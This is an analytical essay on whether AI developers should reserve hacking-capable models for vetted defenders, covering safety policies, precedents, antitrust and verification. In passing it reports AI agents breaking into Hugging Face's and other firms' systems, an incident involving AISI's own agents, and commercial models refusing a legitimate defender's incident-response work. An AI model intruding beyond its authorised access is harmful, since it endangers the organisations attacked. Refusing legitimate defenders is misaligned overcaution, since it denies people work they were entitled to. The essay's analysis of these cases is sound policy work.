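Leading developers have published frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise to pause that accompanied this commitment. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

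Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It now ties its behaviour to its competitors in three cases:

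- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
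- If a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises would not have required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Under the policy, a model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and none of the four capability thresholds concerns hacking. Anthropic therefore chose to undertake Project Glasswing outside these commitments. The policy allows such choices, and Anthropic made this clearer in April by stating that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

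Anthropic also made it somewhat harder to use competitors as an excuse. When a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already exist, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

Critics saw version 3.0 as a retreat. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a "rather negative" initial reaction, but notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi appreciated the honesty but wrote that the company was basically giving up hard commitments in favour of arguments it found reasonable. Both descriptions fit the policy, which keeps Anthropic's current protections but drops the guarantee that it would stop if future ones fell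 short.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had put similar conditions into their frameworks a year earlier. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

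| Framework | Effect of rivals' conduct | Relevance to hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | promises to delay apply if it leads or if rivals are careful | no hacking threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | may relax requirements after a rival's poorly protected release | hacking is a tracked risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | may not adopt its protocols if others don't | hacking is a tracked risk |

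OpenAI's clause is the most relevant to a defender-first release because it covers a rival selling a dangerous hacking model without good filters. The wording of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses is from 2025, and both companies may have changed it since.

Anthropic's changes after the summer were outside the competitor clauses. In October, it updated its roadmap of safety goals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to develop a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed. In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times. The difference suggests how much restraint the company was willing to accept alone, though it said it might lengthen the wait. The rule limits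 Anthropic's internal use of a model, so it does not extend outside defenders' head start.

### GPT-2, the first staged release

OpenAI had tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It feared people would use the model for spam and fake news. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, and it released larger ones in May and August. It released the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, which Commey counts as 264 days after the announcement.

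In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young researchers from Brown University, published their own model of the same size. They followed OpenAI's published description and used roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Their release ended the head start about ten weeks before OpenAI's last stage. Earlier that summer, a student named Connor Leahy had decided not to publish his own replica after discussing it with OpenAI. His decision did little to delay a public replica, because Gokaslan and Cohen reached the opposite conclusion. If publication was a mistake, this is an example of the unilateralist's curse, with two sets of outsiders instead of two companies.

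When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That outcome is consistent with the argument supporters of staged release can make, that the delay gave researchers time to study the risk, and with the critics' argument that there was little risk to begin with.

GPT-2 is also an imperfect guide to hacking models. It gave defenders nothing like a list of flaws to patch, so a longer delay had less obvious value. Two people with modest funds could copy it in about six months, whereas copying Mythos Preview would have been far more expensive. That higher cost gave defenders little time, though, because OpenAI already had a comparable model nearly finished in 2026, whereas the copying of GPT-2 began after its announcement in 2019.

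### Is restriction a sales technique?

Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity with GPT-2, and Anthropic faced the same charge in 2026. Stenberg, who maintains curl, called the Mythos rollout a marketing stunt. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* describes a broader suspicion that executives warn of extreme risks to advertise how powerful their products are and to present themselves as the best people to oversee the technology.

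The independent evidence mostly contradicts the charge that Anthropic exaggerated what the model could do. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step network attack. Klarich, the Palo Alto Networks executive, said further testing had convinced him that the industry wasn't overstating the models' capabilities, according to R&D World. His company sells protection against such models, so AISI's result is better evidence. The critics have a stronger case about the number of serious flaws Anthropic announced, since maintainers rated far fewer of them as severe.

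In a subtler version of this argument, the model was dangerous, but restricting it was also profitable. According to Commey, controlled access gives a developer subscription revenue, dependent users, usage data, and power over companies that build on the model. The developer keeps these gains even if defenders get no useful head start, so it may restrict access more than is good for society. Project Glasswing also introduced the model to some of the world's largest software buyers, with Anthropic covering much of the cost. Commey's argument also applies to open release, since a company may publish weights to undercut a competitor's product or set a technical standard, and leave others to bear the harm from misuse.

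Anthropic replies that restraint has hurt its business. Amodei writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to follow its mission. He has an interest in saying so, and thezvi gives a more mixed assessment: Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. The timing of the November pause could support either view. It came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a fall in the share price would have hurt, but the price rose. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was also facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, which gave it a reason to appear cautious.

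Both motives probably played a part, and a head start is just as useful to defenders if the developer also enjoys the publicity. Which motive is stronger matters more once rivals catch up. An exclusive model impresses customers only while nobody else sells an equal one. After that, withholding it mostly sends buyers to rivals, so a developer that held back for prestige would have no reason to continue. A developer mainly worried about harm would still have a reason if the rival's filters were good.

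### The case for wide verified access

OpenAI argued in April for using automated, objective checks to admit as many legitimate defenders as possible, and it did not base this argument on competition. If the argument is right, even a developer with no rivals should prefer wide verified access to a short list of partners, because far too many people need to protect software for any company to pick them by hand.

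Hugging Face's experience in July shows how denying defenders access to AI models can hinder them. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey recounts that they first tried leading commercial models, which blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence from reaching another company. The commercial providers are unnamed, and nobody measured how much GLM-5.2 helped. Still, Hugging Face was clearly a legitimate defender, and filters designed to stop attackers kept it from getting help from the commercial models during an emergency. Commey suggests that providers prepare an emergency mode for identified responders, with isolated workspaces and records that nobody can secretly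 alter.

Early access may also widen existing inequalities between organisations, because the companies that get it learn how to use such models before others can. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told R&D World that organisations already building AI-based defences would be much better prepared for the next generation of attacks than slower ones.

The main argument against wide access is that verification fails. Suppose each admitted organisation has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its account. The chance that at least one does is about 5% with 50 organisations and 63% with 1,000. Unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview even though Anthropic kept its list short. But one hijacked account does less damage than a public release, because the developer can notice unusual requests and close the account. OpenAI also kept its most permissive version for a smaller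 group, which limits what an attacker could do with most accounts.

Landolt and colleagues' game is compatible with giving access to either a short list of defenders or a wide group, because it has only one defender and so gives no reason to keep the number small. The choice between the two policies therefore depends largely on how many impostors gain access for each additional genuine defender.

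Close rivals strengthen the case for wide access. If a competitor's model will soon be available, an attacker posing as a defender gains less from access to a restricted one, and real defenders have more to gain by starting before attackers can use the competitor's. When a rival is a few weeks behind, a developer that spends those weeks choosing partners may finish at about the time attackers can get similar capability elsewhere.

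## Whether staging needs coordination, and what coordination exists

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decided independently how long to reserve a dangerous model for defenders, and whichever released first shortened the wait for everyone. A common rule could prevent that. Companies and governments signed statements about working together during much of 2026, but nobody has adopted such a rule.

### What a common rule would contain

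A staging rule for several developers would need five parts:

- a shared test of hacking ability, with a score above which the rule applies
- a minimum period in which only vetted defenders can use such a model
- minimum safeguards for the general release that follows
- notice to the other developers, so that they know when the period begins and ends
- a way to check that everyone complies

The test has to come before the release. AISI published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra 89 days after the model came out. The threshold also needs regular revision, because all leading models eventually pass an old test.

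OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, suggested basing shared thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's next fragment is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI suggested the measure with superintelligence in mind. It would be a poor basis for thresholds on hacking ability, which a cyber range tests directly. Extra security training, like that of GPT-5.4-Cyber, can make a model more useful to a hacker without making it much better at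 predicting ordinary text.

The minimum period for each level of capability could start when the first developer gives defenders access, and every developer could release its model at that level once the period ends. This would be simpler than starting a separate period when each developer gives defenders its own model, which would make late developers wait even after attackers can get the same capability elsewhere.

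If Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to wait 90 days from 7 April before general release, OpenAI would have put GPT-5.5 on sale on 6 July, 74 days later than it did, and Anthropic would have held Fable 5 back for almost four more weeks. For a flaw found on the first day, with a patch that took two weeks to write and an average of 63 days to install, the delay would have raised the share of machines protected when GPT-5.5 went on sale from 3% to 70%.

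That comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because GPT-5.5 had filters. People who wanted the model for ordinary programming and defenders outside Project Glasswing would have had to wait 74 days. A better rule would delay only the hacking ability and let developers sell the rest of the model, as Anthropic did when it separated Fable from Mythos. Developers would then have to agree on how hard a filter must be to bypass. The draft jailbreak scale that Anthropic proposed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google could help, but it grades single jailbreaks rather than whole systems.

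### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Software companies already coordinate delays through multi-party vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' products tells them all privately, and they publish the details and patches together on an agreed date. Commey cites work by Arora, Telang and Xu on the best length for such a delay, and notes that a defender-first window has the same structure. A longer delay gives companies more time to patch, but gives others more time to find the flaw independently. With AI models, the corresponding danger is that attackers get a substitute for the withheld model.

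The best-known embargo concerned Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that let a program read data it should not be able to see. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The group that knew about the flaws grew to include the makers of operating systems and the largest cloud companies, and they planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux programmers work in public, and outsiders noticed that they were rushing to change how the system handles memory. In late December, a public message from an AMD engineer gave a clue to the reason. The Register ran the story on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days early.

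Competing processor companies had kept the flaws secret for 216 days, longer than the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues calculated as the best window for Mythos Preview. But they had much stronger incentives to wait than AI developers do. Intel had nothing to gain by publishing early and would have exposed its own customers, whereas an AI developer that releases early wins customers from its rivals. The processor companies also had a limited set of flaws to repair. A hacking model keeps finding new ones, so there is no single date by which defenders will have finished their work.

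Other parts of the Meltdown story apply more directly to AI. Work on the fixes revealed the flaw, just as patches made during a defender-first window can show attackers where to look. Several teams found Meltdown independently within months of each other, although the flaw had been in Intel's chips for about two decades. Rival AI models also tend to arrive close together. Smaller cloud companies that hadn't been told in advance had to react in a hurry, and even those that had been told had trouble. On 22 January, Intel told customers to stop installing one of its fixes because it made some computers restart.

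### Agreements and statements among companies

Many arrangements bear on when developers release hacking models, but none sets a minimum period for defenders.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Binding? | Effect on release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate staging programmes | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | no | each company chooses its own |
| Frontier Model Forum | member companies | no | none |
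| Employees' statement, July | 1,386 employees of AI companies | no | none; asks for tools to slow AI research |
| Open letter, 27 August | more than 150 organisations | no | none |
| Amodei's proposal, September | Anthropic, and OpenAI for one step | only by their own promises | none specific to hacking |
| US–China dialogue, September | the two governments | no | none announced |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Donald Trump and six companies | no | none announced |
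| OpenAI's blueprint, 21 October | OpenAI | no | promises later proposals |
| Tests by AISI and CAISI | developers that submit models | no | advice only |
| EU AI Act | companies that offer large models in the EU | yes | can restrict or withdraw a model |
| US export controls | companies that receive an order | yes | can cut off foreigners |

The separate staging programmes have had the most practical effect so far. TechInformed described the leading laboratories as converging on gated distribution. They did so without any published agreement, and each could have chosen otherwise without breaking a promise to the others. On 7 May, a month after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios, in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), that the model was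 roughly on par with Mythos. Axios also reported that in August OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra after it showed critical hacking ability in safety tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by leading AI companies, would be an obvious place to negotiate a common rule. OpenAI works with competitors there on shared threat models, which describe who might misuse AI and how, because it expects attackers could misuse any company's frontier model. According to Cyber Security News, OpenAI also wanted labs to share information faster through the Forum. Faster sharing could help a company recognise an attacker whom a rival has just banned, but it does not affect when each company releases its models.

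On 27 August, more than 100 companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). TechInformed later counted more than 150 signatories. In the letter, published on OpenAI's website as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they ask governments to expand trusted access faster and AI companies to give defenders models, money and training, but they don't ask anyone to delay a model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but OpenAI's list of signatories does not include Meta, xAI or any of the leading Chinese developers.

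The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), addresses a different danger, which is that AI may soon automate AI research. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that research, though they can't commit their employers to anything. Such tools could also help enforce a staging rule. If governments could verify that a laboratory had slowed its research, they could probably verify that it had kept a finished model from customers.

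In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, independent experts with access like an employee's. Second, democratic governments and industry would together control the pace of AI. Third, the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Amodei writes that it has since begun working with such evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

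The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories, and describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. The membership is useful because it includes the two American developers missing from the August letter. The companies would have to make a promise about staging before an auditor could check whether they kept it.

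OpenAI's proposals became more detailed in the autumn but did not cover release dates. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. A month later OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint for using what it calls the "defender's window". OpenAI wants governments to require developers, and the companies that host or deploy their models, to secure the systems they control. It also wants public institutions to become better at testing models before release. The blueprint left the pace of development to a later document. The statement of 30 November addressed it but, as InfoCom notes, left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play.

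### What governments can do

AISI and CAISI test some models before release, with the developers' cooperation. An institute that sees several companies' unreleased models knows more about how close they are than any one of the companies does. It could therefore give the notice that a common rule requires, without competitors telling each other their plans. Neither institute can order a delay, but CAISI's opinion evidently mattered in June, when it reviewed the safeguards of Fable 5 before the Department of Commerce let the model return.

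Amodei wants to turn this into a legal power. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the five principles he proposed for federal law in November. Two matter most for staging. A government body or approved third party would have to test and audit frontier models, and the authorities could block the release, training or internal use of any that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also block models whose security fell short of a standard tied to their capabilities. These rules would cover the test, the minimum safeguards and the check on compliance. They would not guarantee defenders a head start, because a developer with good enough filters could release its model immediately.

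The European Union already has some of these powers. Under its AI Act, the makers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with cyber attacks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply and, in serious cases, demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These rules apply equally to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, which is true of no other arrangement in the table. But the Commission's powers are mainly useful after a model has reached the market, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

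In June, the United States told Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreigners. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that other countries' access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, even from allies. It recommends that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a reserve. If many states follow this advice, demand will grow for capable open-weight models, which end a defender-first window more completely than anything else.

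According to GMT8 Press's *Cybersecurity leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), a group of security executives led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, also objected to the order. They argued that it would hurt defenders more than attackers, since other leading models had the same weakness. A rule for every model above a threshold would avoid this problem because it would also cover rivals' models.

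The United States and China have little coordination beyond a channel for talking. After the two presidents met in September, the US government announced a hotline for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The hotline could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems by accident. Neither side announced any commitment on when its companies may release hacking models or publish their weights.

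### Would an agreement be legal?

Competition law forbids rivals to agree on limiting what they sell, and a promise between them to keep a product off the market for 90 days looks very much like such an agreement. A good motive doesn't automatically make it lawful. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, sharing technical facts, such as how an attack works or how to block it, is unlikely to cause legal trouble. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also said this in a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity. Talks about release dates, capabilities or the pace of development come much closer to what the law forbids.

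The five parts of a common rule therefore carry different legal risks. Companies could probably develop a shared test lawfully. Minimum safeguards are riskier, because a demanding standard can shut out smaller competitors. The minimum period and the notice to rivals are the riskiest, and they are the parts that would lengthen the defenders' head start.

American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that big companies would use the combination to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law was sufficient but offered to meet any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to sell safe products, and that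 genuine cooperation on security is already legal.

A company that wants more certainty can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would object. Mondaq cautions that a favourable answer only affects what the department will do. A customer or an excluded competitor could still sue. Congress could give firmer protection through a safe harbour, a law that shields specified conduct from liability.

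Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the leading laboratories are asking Congress for one, so that they can cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. The think tank would have Congress grant it on the condition that laboratories using it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once these pass independent risk evaluations. This trade could defeat the purpose of a defender-first release, because attackers could download models similar to the protected ones on a known schedule, unless the evaluations held back those that are good at hacking.

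The FTC's investigation of the industry doesn't settle the question either, because it reportedly concerns safety rather than collusion. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, so Amodei's September call for coordination cannot have caused it. Still, a company whose safety records the FTC is examining has good reason to avoid discussing release dates with a competitor.

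Two routes are safer. Each company can stage its releases independently, even if it watches what the others do, because antitrust law forbids agreements rather than similar behaviour. Alternatively, a government can require staging. American law allows competitors to lobby together for such a requirement, and complying with it is not a conspiracy.

### Checking that everyone complies

OpenAI complained on 30 November that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Outsiders know even less. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could tell that the company had postponed its training run, since nobody else saw the original date. The post does accept that something moved, because Anthropic mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false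 statement carries legal risk.

A staging rule would be easier to check than a pause in training. Anyone can see when a model goes on sale, and independent testers can try to get past its filters. But outsiders can't see when a developer first had the model. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If the common 90-day clock had started in February, it would have run out in May. Starting the clock when defenders get access would make the start date easier to check, since some 50 organisations know that date.

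A developer could also avoid the rule by testing its model badly, since a model with too small a budget or no supporting software may score below the threshold. AISI and CAISI could catch this by running the test themselves, and embedded evaluators could see whether the company's own staff got better results in private. But the rule can't depend on a single tester. When AISI paused its riskiest evaluations after the incident with its own agents, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before the tests fully resumed.

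### Companies and governments with reasons to stay out

A capable company that hasn't joined an agreement profits most from it, because its competitors have promised not to sell. A rule would therefore need to include developers such as Meta. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an August BBC report that Meta had become the latest company to say its AI had hacked another firm. The break-in is a reason to include Meta, though it doesn't prove that Meta had a model as good as Mythos Preview, since weaker models had also breached real organisations.

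Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, made the opposite complaint about Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objected that Amodei did not explain who would control the regulator. A threshold based on hacking ability would answer part of the first objection, because a small company would have no duties until it built a dangerous model. The company would then face the same costs as Anthropic with far less money to pay them.

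Governments have their own reasons to resist a strict rule. Many use hacking for espionage and war, and a flaw is useful for this only while it stays unpatched. The WannaCry attack relied on an exploit that the US National Security Agency had reportedly used for years before it leaked. A government that tests models before release, or gets early access as a defender, may learn about flaws that it would rather exploit than report.

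The same access can also serve defence. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes NATO's use of the company's models to protect allied networks, at up to 300 billion tokens a month. OpenAI also supported a 2026 exercise in which participants built and deployed AI agents for cyber operations. A staging rule that admits governments as defenders would need a way to separate the two uses, and no published proposal described here contains one.

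Distrust between states makes coordination harder. Intel told US lawmakers in 2018 that it had not informed the government's cyber-response team about the Spectre and Meltdown chip flaws before the news broke. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had informed some customers in China. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. An American developer might therefore hesitate to share early findings with Chinese partners, and China has as much reason to distrust a programme that the US government helps to vet.

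### Is coordination necessary?

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees, says every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI reported that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic postponed a training run in the autumn, and Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If restraint is this much of a disadvantage, the argument goes, companies will keep shortening their pauses and delays until a common rule stops them.

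The dates fit this argument. In the spring, the public waited 63 days for a Mythos-class model from Anthropic, but by November neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made the public wait for a new general model. But the companies could also have shortened the wait because they trusted their filters more. Nearly eight months after the Glasswing announcement, neither company openly sold its best exploit-writing ability, though no agreement required them to withhold it.

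The record supports the claim that, without an agreement, nobody can promise defenders a head start of a particular length. Any of several companies may end it next week, so a hospital can't plan around it. The record doesn't support the stronger claim that nobody will stage a release without an agreement.

### Is independent staging enough?

Supporters of independent staging can point out that developers have already done much of it. It avoids the trouble with competition law, lets each developer act without checking on the others, and can be adjusted quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, it began with selected customers and planned to admit all approved penetration testers over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A fixed 90-day minimum for each model would have been slower to adjust if the first weeks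 went well or badly.

This approach depends on every capable developer having filters that work, because attackers can go to the provider with the weakest ones. That is a risky assumption, since outside tests of filters have had mixed results and there are no published tests of Meta's or xAI's.

The clearest failure came on day 143, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. An agreement among American companies would not have prevented this; only an arrangement that included Chinese developers could have, and the US–China dialogue has produced nothing of the kind. Among American companies, coordination could add to independent staging mainly by setting a common minimum for the filters. This would hinder honest users little if companies set it well, and it would require the provider with the weakest filters to strengthen them.

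### Should the effort go into faster defence?

OpenAI has argued since April that hacking ability won't stay concentrated in a few companies. If that is right, money and political attention spent on an agreement might do more good if spent on helping defenders. OpenAI has since committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak programme. It wants defenders with few resources to use this access within six months, starting with operators of essential services such as water and electricity.

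Some early results are encouraging. OpenAI reports that Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used its models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. The EU's cyber agency and its partner CERT-EU used models to search 27 software projects for vulnerabilities, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. The Polish case is more persuasive because the team also checked whether the fixes stopped real attacks.

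But subsidised access mostly pays for finding flaws, and the longest delays come later. CNA reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped OpenAI write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, and that OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with suggested patches. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source volunteers. The two companies could reduce the volunteers' work by comparing findings before sending them, a kind of technical sharing that competition authorities already accept. The signatories of the August letter asked for hands-on help with deploying tools and checking fixes, which addresses the later delays better than more access does.

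A short agreement could still hold. A 90-day agreement that began on 7 April would have expired before Moonshot offered Kimi K3 without effective safeguards on day 100 and before GLM-5.3's weights came out on day 143. This assumes that Meta's Muse Spark, released on day 1, was no substitute for Mythos Preview. CAISI estimates that open-weight models lag by about four months, and Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On either estimate, another 90-day agreement might also last, but a year-long one would probably fail.

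Faster defence would make a short agreement more useful. With an average installation time of 63 days, a patch that is ready on the first day reaches 76% of machines within 90 days. If defenders cut the average to 21 days, the patch would reach the same share in 30 days. Developers would find 30 days much easier to accept than 90, because they would lose less revenue and a rival outside the agreement would have less time to take their customers.
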